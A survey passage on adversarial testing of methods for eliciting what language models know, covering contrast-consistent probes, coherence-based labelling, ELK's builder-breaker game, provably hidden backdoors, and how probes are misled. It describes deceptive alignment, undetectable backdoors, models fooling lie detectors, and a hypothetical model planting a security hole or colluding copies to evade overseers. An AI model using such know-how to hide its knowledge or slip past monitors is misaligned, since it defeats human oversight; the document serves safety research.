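# Red-team and blue-team tests of methods for eliciting what AI models know

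## What knowledge elicitation is and why it is tested adversarially

Knowledge elicitation is the attempt to get an AI model to reveal what it internally treats as true, even if its default answer would be different. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict text and then answer people's questions. Here, a model "knows" an answer if its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) contain the answer in a form that a suitable tool could read, even when the written reply is different.

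*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from Paul Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its usual name. ARC saw the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report's example, quoted in GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner picks actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has to represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't show it.

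Suppose people train that model to answer questions and grade its answers using what they can see. Two different policies would earn the same grades. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes them in ARC's terms: a "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Their answers match when the judge's evidence is good but differ on the questions where people most need help.

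Ordinary training can lead a model to produce false statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that a model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model whose reward depends on human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. The usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes, but this is potentially dangerous if the model has learned deceptive behaviour.

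Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge models have but don't express. They gave three open models about 1,700 factual questions (such as a person's spouse or a book's author) and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then tested whether correct answers were ranked above wrong ones more reliably by the probabilities the model assigns to its own words or by a small classifier that reads its activations. The classifier ranked better on all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked first a correct answer that the model never produced in 1,000 samples. But the classifier was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, which nobody has for the questions that motivate the field.

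The lack of answers also makes failure hard to notice, because on a question nobody can check, a wrong output looks just like a right one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, call these failures silent. They give the example of a method that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways humans would not notice. If the method were inadequate, that might stay hidden until something went badly wrong. This is why testers use adversarial tests, in which they build a case that is likely to mislead the method, keep the true answers, and see what the method does.

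### Probes and contrast pairs

Many elicitation methods use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. To train a supervised probe, researchers collect statements known to be true or false, run each through the model, record the activations at one layer (usually at the last word or word fragment), and fit a logistic regression to the true/false labels. The regression gives a direction in activation space, and a new statement's score is its position along that direction.

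A contrast pair makes the comparison more precise by using the same question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" version is true and the "No" version is false. The two versions also end in different words, so the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". Most of the remaining difference within a pair should then reflect which answer is true, provided nothing else changes along with truth.

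Burns and colleagues used such pairs to fit a probe with no labels at all. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), exploits the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Write *p*⁺ for the probability of truth that the probe assigns to the "Yes" version, and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. For each question the loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,\, p^-)^2$$

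The left-hand term, the consistency loss, penalizes a probe when its two probabilities don't add up to 1. Alone, it would be zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The right-hand term, the confidence loss, adds 0.25 per question for that probe, because it penalizes a probe when the smaller of the two probabilities isn't near zero. The confidence loss alone would be zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything, but the consistency loss adds 1 per question in that case. A probe that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 has a total loss of only 0.0025.

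The CCS loss is the same whether the probe gives the two statements in a pair probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.05 and 0.95. It therefore separates the pairs into two groups without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this without labels, but their evaluation used whichever of the two readings was more accurate. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with the correct labels. The last figure is a ceiling, and it shows that the activations held a good deal more information than CCS extracted. Because nothing in the loss is specific to truth, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS may settle on other features entirely.

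### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, worked with the model's text predictions instead of its activations. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a pile of unlabelled claims and searches for the set of True/False labels *D* with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

To compute *P*, mutual predictability, the algorithm takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their current labels, and records the log-probability the model gives to the claim's own label. *P* is the sum of these log-probabilities. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked True. The constant α sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

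The paper illustrates this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The consistency rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them combine honesty with hacking or lying with correct code, and in these one label does little to help predict the next. The other two combine honesty with correct code or lying with hacking. The model finds honesty with correct code more probable because it has already learned how the word "harmless" is used. The model's earlier training therefore settles the choice between these last two labellings, which CCS leaves open.

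A thousand claims have too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts from a few random labels, typically eight. Then it draws a claim, assigns the label the model finds most probable given the other labelled claims, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which lets the search escape a bad start.

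After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, Llama models judged solutions to school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset) with 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% after training on correct labels and 67.0% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9%, 92.0% and 63.0%. The maths result is the better evidence, because Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA relies on which answers share a true label. This gives ICM part of the answer key, though it is supposed to use none of it. They also had trouble reproducing ICM from its published code. On one dataset, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

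Wen and colleagues themselves found a task where ICM does no better than guessing. The task was to pick the better of two poems, and they defined the better poem as the one that mentions the sun. No model could know this private preference, and ICM can't discover it by making the labels coherent with each other.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the components of ICM separately and found that one of them, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, works nearly as well alone. The researcher first asks the model to label some claims without examples, then picks eight of its answers (half True, half False) and puts them in the prompt as examples for a new batch. The answers to that batch become the examples for the next round. With a consistency check added, the procedure recovered 83–100% of the gap between prompting the model with no examples and prompting it with many correct labels. Each round carries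 forward the pattern in the previous round's answers, even if that pattern is wrong.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a single theory of ICM, bootstrapping and debate, in which all three push towards labels that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. The paper's guarantee holds when that model already approximates the process that generated the data well. If the model instead assigns a higher probability to some consistent human error than to the truth, the same optimisation would favour the error.

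### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels only where people can supply them. Researchers train on easy questions with known answers and hope the result carries over to hard ones. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions to maths word problems.

An early result supported this approach. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-70b either easy or hard examples in its prompt and tested it only on hard questions. On two of their benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, the model did equally well with either kind of example. Their explanation was that it had learned the material in pretraining, so a few examples of any difficulty were enough to bring it out.

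Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated each question by how thousands of language models had done on it, sorted six datasets into ten bins of rising difficulty, fine-tuned on one bin at a time and tested on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and weakened with distance, sometimes leaving the model with a lower score than before fine-tuning. The studies differ in training method and in how they measure difficulty, so they don't directly contradict each other. Human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade, barely correlated with how hard the questions were for models. This may be the bigger problem for elicitation, because people choose the "easy" training set by human standards.

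### AUROC and balanced accuracy

Most of these methods output a score for each statement, and the most common summary of the scores is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a method ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The method orders five of the six true–false pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the method ranks almost every pair backwards, so its scores are closely related to truth but reversed. Some evaluations of CCS reverse the scores if that gives a higher AUROC, which turns 0.02 into 0.98. A user without the correct answers could not make that choice.

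Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true items and the accuracy on false items, so a method can't score well just by always giving the more common answer. If 95 of 100 computer commands are safe, a detector that calls everything safe is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off between "true" and "false". A method can score every true item above every false one, for an AUROC of 1, and still have a balanced accuracy of 50% because all its scores fall on the same side of the cut-off.

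### What a good benchmark score leaves open

On most standard datasets, the true answer is also the one an educated person would give, the one the instructions call for, and the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a method that tracks any of these will score well.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the point with a small game. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In ally conversations, the labels for "the bit is 1" are identical to the labels for "the prescribed answer is 1", so training a truth probe only on these conversations gives the same probe as training it to detect the prescribed answer. In rival conversations the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1, but the ally data don't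 determine either value. With one Llama model, two probes both scored 100% on held-out ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for truth and the other 0.080.

The game is artificial in that the prompt states the bit outright, so a probe may only be reading a stored copy of the input. But the ambiguity in the labels does not depend on that, and it also appears in realistic probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. One lie detector from earlier work scored 0.032 on these questions, after scoring 0.906 at separating a model's honest answers from the falsehoods it told in the role of a flat-earther or an astrologer.

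More varied training data can fix some of this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes that scored above 0.95 AUROC within their own subject area but only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the areas together did well on each of them, including sycophancy. So the model did have a general representation of truth, which the probes trained on narrower data had missed. But training the broader probe required labelled examples of sycophantic lies, and label-free elicitation is meant for situations where nobody can produce such examples.

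Even methods that learn very little score well on the standard datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that prompting a model with randomly labeled examples was enough to recover 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. They concluded that coming close to the ceiling on such data is "not a very high bar" and called for adversarial datasets. Canavan and colleagues say the usual datasets are easy because they have equal numbers of true and false items, a definite answer to every question, and no salient non-truth feature, meaning a property other than truth that stands out strongly in the model's internal representation.

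### Two teams and four choices

In an adversarial test, a red team builds cases meant to make an elicitation method fail, and a blue team designs or applies the method. A case can be a dataset whose questions are chosen or altered to mislead, with the model left unchanged, or it can be a model trained to mislead or to hide something. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives this format some official backing. It asks whether ICM-style training could correct a model that starts out adversarial and misaligned. It also cites an example to follow, a game in which researchers compete to detect misalignment that others have planted.

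Anyone who runs such a test makes four choices, and the same method can come out looking strong or weak depending on them.

Adversarial tests differ in who builds the test case. Often the method's own designers do. Burns and colleagues tested CCS with prompts full of wrong answers, and it held up. Wen and colleagues wrote the sun-poem task to test their own method. Both tests were informative, but designers tend to test for failures they have already thought of. An outside red team has more reason to look for failures the designers missed.

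Tests also differ in what each team is allowed to see. The blue team might have the model's activations or only its replies, and a few labelled easy questions or none. Canavan and colleagues barred their methods from using any information about which misleading features were in the training data, how many items were true, or whether every item had a true answer. What the red team sees matters as much, because an adaptive red team, which sees the method or its results before building the next case, poses a much harder test than one that sees neither.

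How to interpret a high score depends on what was hidden from the blue team until it fixed its method. von Klinski and colleagues proposed a new probe that scored a perfect 1.000 on all three of their tests for misleading features. They say this is not very surprising, because they designed the probe's training data to separate truth from those features. High scores on these tests also may not carry over to other conditions. On the model Gemma 4, an older probe was nearly perfect on the same three tests but scored 0.171 when honest and false answers both appeared under a prompt that told the model to play a deluded character.

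The remaining choice is how to combine the scores. Suppose a blue team submits a probe and a red team tests it on three cases, scored by AUROC. The probe gets 0.92 on ordinary maths solutions and 0.90 on solutions with stray punctuation. It gets 0.55 on the third case, where a character in the prompt endorses one of the solutions, often a wrong one. The average is 0.79 and the worst-case score is 0.55.

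A user who sees only the average would expect the probe to order about four in five true–false pairs correctly wherever it is applied, but it does that in none of the three cases. The average also depends on the mix of cases. Adding seventeen more like the first two, at 0.91 each, would raise it to 0.89 without any improvement in the third. A user who sees only the 0.55 would conclude that the probe is close to worthless, which is wrong for the first two cases but may still be the safer belief. Without labels, this user can't be sure which of the three cases their own data resembles.

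The 0.55 on the third case should also be compared with the score of a probe trained on the correct labels. If that probe reaches 0.93, the information was there and the method missed it. If it reaches only 0.57, the red team has built a case that almost nothing could solve, and we learn little about elicitation from the low score. The worst case also depends on which cases the red team thought to build. If it had stopped after two, the published minimum would have been 0.90, even though the probe being tested was just as easy to mislead.

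## What theory says about the worst case

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC's 2021 report treats research on elicitation as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train a model to answer honestly, and a "breaker" describes a model on which that training would fail. The model described only has to be logically and physically possible. The breaker doesn't have to build it or argue that anyone is likely to encounter it. The builder then has to propose a better method.

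In the report's running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The builder proposes adding a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions, and training it on scenes simple enough for people to label correctly. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a "human simulator", which answers as a person watching the footage would. It gets every training question right, but if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, it answers that the diamond is safe. If some labels are wrong, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and an honest reporter doesn't.

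In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes for getting past every counterexample listed up to then. ARC had new counterexamples for those too. One family of proposals, which earned honourable mentions, rewarded reporters whose answers vary between scenes that look the same on camera, since the human simulator's answers don't. The breaker's counterexample was a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers vary, but they have nothing to do with what happened. A prize-winning proposal required answers to change only a little when the model's internal state changes a little. This fails if the model stores its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the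 meaning.

The breaker is about as adaptive as a red team can get, because it sees the whole method, moves last and never has to train anything. A method that survived would have passed a very hard test, but a defeat is only weak evidence of how the method would do on an ordinary model.

### Any yes/no feature can have zero CCS loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, gives a probe with the lowest possible Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) loss. A low CCS loss therefore doesn't show that a probe has found what the model knows.

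Let *h*(*q*) be 1 if question *q* has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" version of the question the probability *p*⁺ = *h* and the "No" version *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Putting these into the loss gives

$$L = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

The consistency term vanishes because the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term vanishes because *h* is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. The correct answer appears nowhere in the calculation. Here is the probe for the feature "the question mentions an animal":

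| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal? | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The animal probe is right about cats and Paris and wrong about 7 and spiders, which is no better than guessing. A probe for the truth would also have a loss of zero. Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 different yes/no features, and all of them have a loss of zero. One of these features gives the correct answer to all four questions, and another gives the wrong answer to all four.

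Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the paper proves a second theorem for them. You can turn any trained probe into one that gives whatever answers you choose by replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value wherever its verdict differs from your choice. A pair at 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the verdict and leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it only rewards probabilities near 0. The paper corrects this by also rewarding probabilities near 1. The confidence term is then 0.01 for both pairs, so the loss can't distinguish the two probes.

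The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, or even that a linear probe can express them. A CCS probe reads a single direction in the activations, so when there are far more questions than activation dimensions, it can't express most labellings. The features it can express are those the model represents in a simple form. These may include truth, but they may also include the presence of a stray word or a character's opinion, both of which CCS probes picked up in the paper's experiments.

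*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* disputes Burns's suggestion that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. It argues that representing what many different people believe, including political groups, superstitious people and celebrities, helps a model predict text from the internet. More consistency rules would exclude a feature such as "the prompt ends in *banana*", which doesn't obey much logic, but they wouldn't exclude the beliefs of a consistent person who is wrong. A direction in activation space that represents those beliefs is another form of the human simulator.

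### A formal game between attacker and defender

If the red team can describe any possible model, the blue team might never win. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for a restriction on the red team that gives the blue team a chance of winning. They study backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a particular input (the trigger) and almost nowhere else. They are motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. A model that answers honestly except when it can lie without being caught would fit the same description.

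The game fixes a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It then goes as follows:

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
3. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger *x*\*.
4. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, and may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
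5. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the whole function and draw random examples of its behaviour, and must say which of the two pairs it has.

The defender can always win half the time by guessing. A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability close to 1 whatever the attacker does.

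The order of the moves matters, and so does choosing the trigger at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ only on that input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. Even a random trigger isn't enough if the attacker knows it before choosing *f*. Suppose every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. The attacker could pick the *f* that answers "yes" to the trigger, then pick an *f*\* that answers "yes" to some other random input instead. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, it would see a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated random input, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart.

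With the order as it stands, and with unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The sixteen features of the four questions above, for example, have a VC dimension of 4. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

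$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where *d* is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins reliably only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*.

Otherwise, the attacker wins by using *d* inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker picks a pattern at random and flips the answer on the trigger, which changes the answers on a fraction 1/*d* of the inputs. The new pattern looks just as random as the old one, so the defender cannot tell whether an answer was flipped.

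When ε is small, the defender can try to reconstruct the original function. It draws a limited number of examples from the function it received, learns a new function from them, and uses that to predict the answer on the input it has to judge. A small enough sample will probably miss all the inputs that the attacker changed, so the prediction will be close to the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a backdoor if the majority vote disagrees with the function it received. With *d* = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time using samples of about 20,000 examples. With ε = 1/100, the attack in the previous paragraph works.

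This defence takes exponential time, and a defender with a realistic time limit may have no defence at all. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can put a backdoor into a Boolean circuit so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than chance, even when the defender can read every gate. The attacker takes a circuit that computes a random-looking function, reverses its answer on the trigger, and hides the change with a cryptographic scrambling procedure. Full access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will find what is in them.

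Detecting a backdoor is easy for some classes of functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. About one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches a given leaf at depth 20, so a backdoor that changes few answers has to involve a deep leaf. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor by checking the depth of the leaf its input reaches. This check relies on how the function computes its answer and doesn't require learning a replacement function. Nobody knows of an equivalent check for neural networks.

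The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives several reasons these results may not carry over to deceptive models. An unconstrained attacker always wins, and any constraint that gives the defender a chance may be unrealistic. The learn-and-vote defence works by avoiding a random trigger, but a deceptive model would choose when to act by reasoning about its situation. Learning a new model might also produce another deceptive one. On the other hand, developers can watch the whole training process, which the game's defender can't. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and training records might play a similar role. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations or the attacker has limited compute.

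### When coherent labels are accurate

The theory of coherence optimisation is more encouraging for the blue team. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defines the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to all the answers together. Without the minus sign, it is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model. Internal coherence maximisation uses a close relative, in which each answer depends on all the others and not only on the earlier ones.

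The paper illustrates the definition with sauces. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "mayonnaise on burgers and mayonnaise on fries", and 0.175 to each of the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Considered separately, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair. Choosing the most coherent answers can therefore mean rejecting the model's best answer to each separate question, which helps when the separate answers contain scattered errors that can be corrected using the other answers.

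The paper proves a guarantee for a procedure that balances coherence against accuracy on *N* randomly chosen questions with known answers. If *B* is the number of bits needed to write down the true answers, then with probability 1 − δ

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4B + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

For *N* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, if the true answers take 50 bits, the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 85%. If they take 5,000 bits, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The bound thus quantifies how well the pretrained model must already predict the truth. According to the paper, this is a worst-case lower bound, and a method with the best such bound could still perform worse than others on typical problems.

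The guarantee also needs those *N* known answers, which unsupervised elicitation doesn't have. The paper conjectures that pretraining has in effect supplied them, so that maximising coherence alone should give the same result. Label-free methods rely on this conjecture, which the paper supports only with a heuristic argument.

According to the paper, the model must start out truthful enough that the true set of answers is more coherent than the average set drawn from the model. That condition seems too weak if coherence alone determines which set is chosen. Suppose a model gives a false set of answers a probability of 0.4, the true set 0.35, and twenty-five other sets 0.01 each. The true set takes 1.5 bits to encode and the average set 2.7, so the condition holds, but the most coherent set is the false one. Some known answers could lead to the true set being chosen anyway. Without them, the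 true set has to be the most coherent of all.

A red team has two obvious ways to stop coherence from favouring the truth. It can choose questions on which some other pattern is easier to predict than truth, or it can train the model until falsehoods fit together better, in which case relying on coherence may amplify the fault. The paper is more optimistic and argues that any answer plausible across many related questions at once would have to be true. In its supporting experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, and a far smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did, so the coherence-based score favoured the honest ones.

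This result is promising, but the red team was weak. GPT-5 had instructions to be convincing but no training to beat the coherence score. A consistent false worldview, or a faithful simulation of one person's beliefs, is plausible across many questions without being true. Another experiment in the same paper hints at this problem. After 2,048 rounds of coherence optimisation on twelve scientific and four emotional questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the scientific ones in the emotional style too, describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The setup was lightly cherry-picked and measured style instead of correctness, but the process settled on a single persona, and the objective did not require that persona to be accurate.

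Pushing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy without any red team. On school maths problems, the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the answers.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows that incoherence between a predictor's answers can be used to prove miscalibration without labels. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. If the average probabilities it gives to a set of statements and to their negations don't add up to 1, at least one set of answers must be miscalibrated. Kato used more refined checks of this kind on four predictors and two datasets, and all seven confirmatory tests found some miscalibration. But a model whose answers are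 always coherent passes every such check, even if they have little to do with reality. A test that uses only consistency therefore can't detect a red team that keeps its falsehoods consistent.

### Proxy failures that testers can verify

Meta-level adversarial evaluation is one way to find out whether a method fails on an actual model. Testers search for models that fool an oversight process, meaning the people, often with AI assistance, who judge what a model does. The red team trains a model to do things that the overseers approve of but the testers know to be bad, whereas ordinary red-teaming looks for inputs on which a model fails. In a test of elicitation, a probe could replace the overseers, and the red team would look for a model whose false answers the probe scores as true.

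The testers use a proxy failure, a bad outcome that they can verify and that should be about as hard to get past the overseers as the real failure. They can get one in four ways.

The simplest method is to check more carefully than is practical in everyday oversight. If overseers normally skim a piece of code, the testers can have a specialist go through it line by line. This only reveals failures that a specialist would notice.

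When even specialists might miss a failure, the testers can give the bad action a visible effect. Suppose they worry that a coding model will plant a security hole and quietly use it to take over a server. The red team trains a model to write code that passes review and then deletes a particular file on that server, which it has no permission to delete. Anyone can check whether the file is gone. The hard part of both actions is getting access without the reviewers noticing, so a model that can't delete the file probably couldn't take over the server.

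The testers can also move to a setting where they know more than the overseers. To learn whether mathematicians in a young field would spot bad research advice, they can run the test in an established field, with overseers who know about as little of it as those mathematicians know of theirs. Experts in the established field then grade the result. For forecasts, the overseers can judge predictions about a past political crisis using only what people knew at the time, while the testers look up what happened.

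Finally, the red team can train two copies of the model to contradict each other while both satisfy the overseers. If this succeeds, the overseers are approving false answers from at least one copy, even if nobody can tell which. Failure doesn't prove that the oversight is good, because the overseers may be pushing every model towards the same wrong answer. Kato found the same limit for coherence checks.

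This approach works only if the testers have a fair idea of how a model might deceive them. Thinking of a deception is usually easier than carrying it out, so this requirement is less demanding than it sounds. The approach works better for flagrant misbehaviour than for answers that are merely less helpful than they could have been. When the overseers rely on copies of the model under test, the copies might collude, and early attempts to define the test formally for this case all ran into counterexamples. A red team may also fail simply because it trained its model badly. Even a convincing pass applies only to one model in one setting, so testers would have to repeat the test for each new use.

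### Possible failures and likely ones

A counterexample proves that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Fourteen of the sixteen features on the four questions are neither the truth nor its reverse, but CCS doesn't have a fourteen-in-sixteen chance of going wrong, because training doesn't pick features at random. It favours whatever stands out in the activations, and finding out what that is requires running the method on a real model. Likewise, ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce a scrambled circuit like the one in the backdoor proof. It considers a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since people still can't understand most of what goes on inside a trained network.

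Researchers disagree about whether a method should have to withstand every failure that someone can describe, but proving that a failure is possible does rule out some arguments for the method. For example, low loss alone cannot show that a CCS probe has found what a model knows, because a probe that detects animals can have the same loss.

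## Misleading datasets with the model left unchanged

The easiest way to find out what misleads a method on a real model is to change only the text the model reads. Testers add a distraction to questions with known answers and check whether the method's output follows the answers or the distraction.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

The 2023 paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, which proves that any yes/no feature can have zero CCS loss, also reports the experiments that later dataset tests have built on. The researchers made contrast pairs from film reviews, with one version ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added one more word to both versions of each pair, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They ran the text through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and fitted 50 CCS probes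 that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to about 50%, and many of the probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly.

Other unsupervised methods did the same, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most and does not use logical consistency. Across the paper's experiments, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS's results depend mostly on the contrast pairs and little on the CCS loss.

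Real datasets rarely contain stray words like "banana", so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear effect. The paper also points out that a probe may only be detecting whether two words match, since a word such as "positive" appears twice when the answer agrees with Alice. The probe would still have failed to find the truth, but the result would be weak evidence that probes confuse a model's knowledge with its representation of someone else's beliefs.

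A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the test question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then got companies wrong, as Alice would, while staying accurate on other topics. PCA mostly stayed accurate on both companies and other topics.

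The researchers also found large differences in probe accuracy without planting anything in the data. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised probes more accurate. Someone without the answers would have no principled way to choose between the prompts with and without that instruction.

A logistic regression trained on the correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the distractions had not removed the answers from the activations. But the paper reports the regression's accuracy on its training data, which is usually higher than accuracy on new questions.

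### Normalising each cluster separately

"Banana" has an effect even though it ends both versions of a pair and should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the word doesn't cancel if the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", because the gap between the two versions then depends on the extra word.

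Suppose that, along some direction in activation space, the "positive" version is 3 units above the "negative" version on Banana prompts and 1 unit above on Shed prompts. A good review adds half a unit to the gap and a bad one subtracts half a unit. The usual normalisation subtracts the average gap over the whole dataset, which is 2. The alternative subtracts the average gap for each word separately.

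| Prompt | Gap | Minus the overall average | Minus the average for that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good review, Banana | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad review, Banana | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Good review, Shed | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad review, Shed | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
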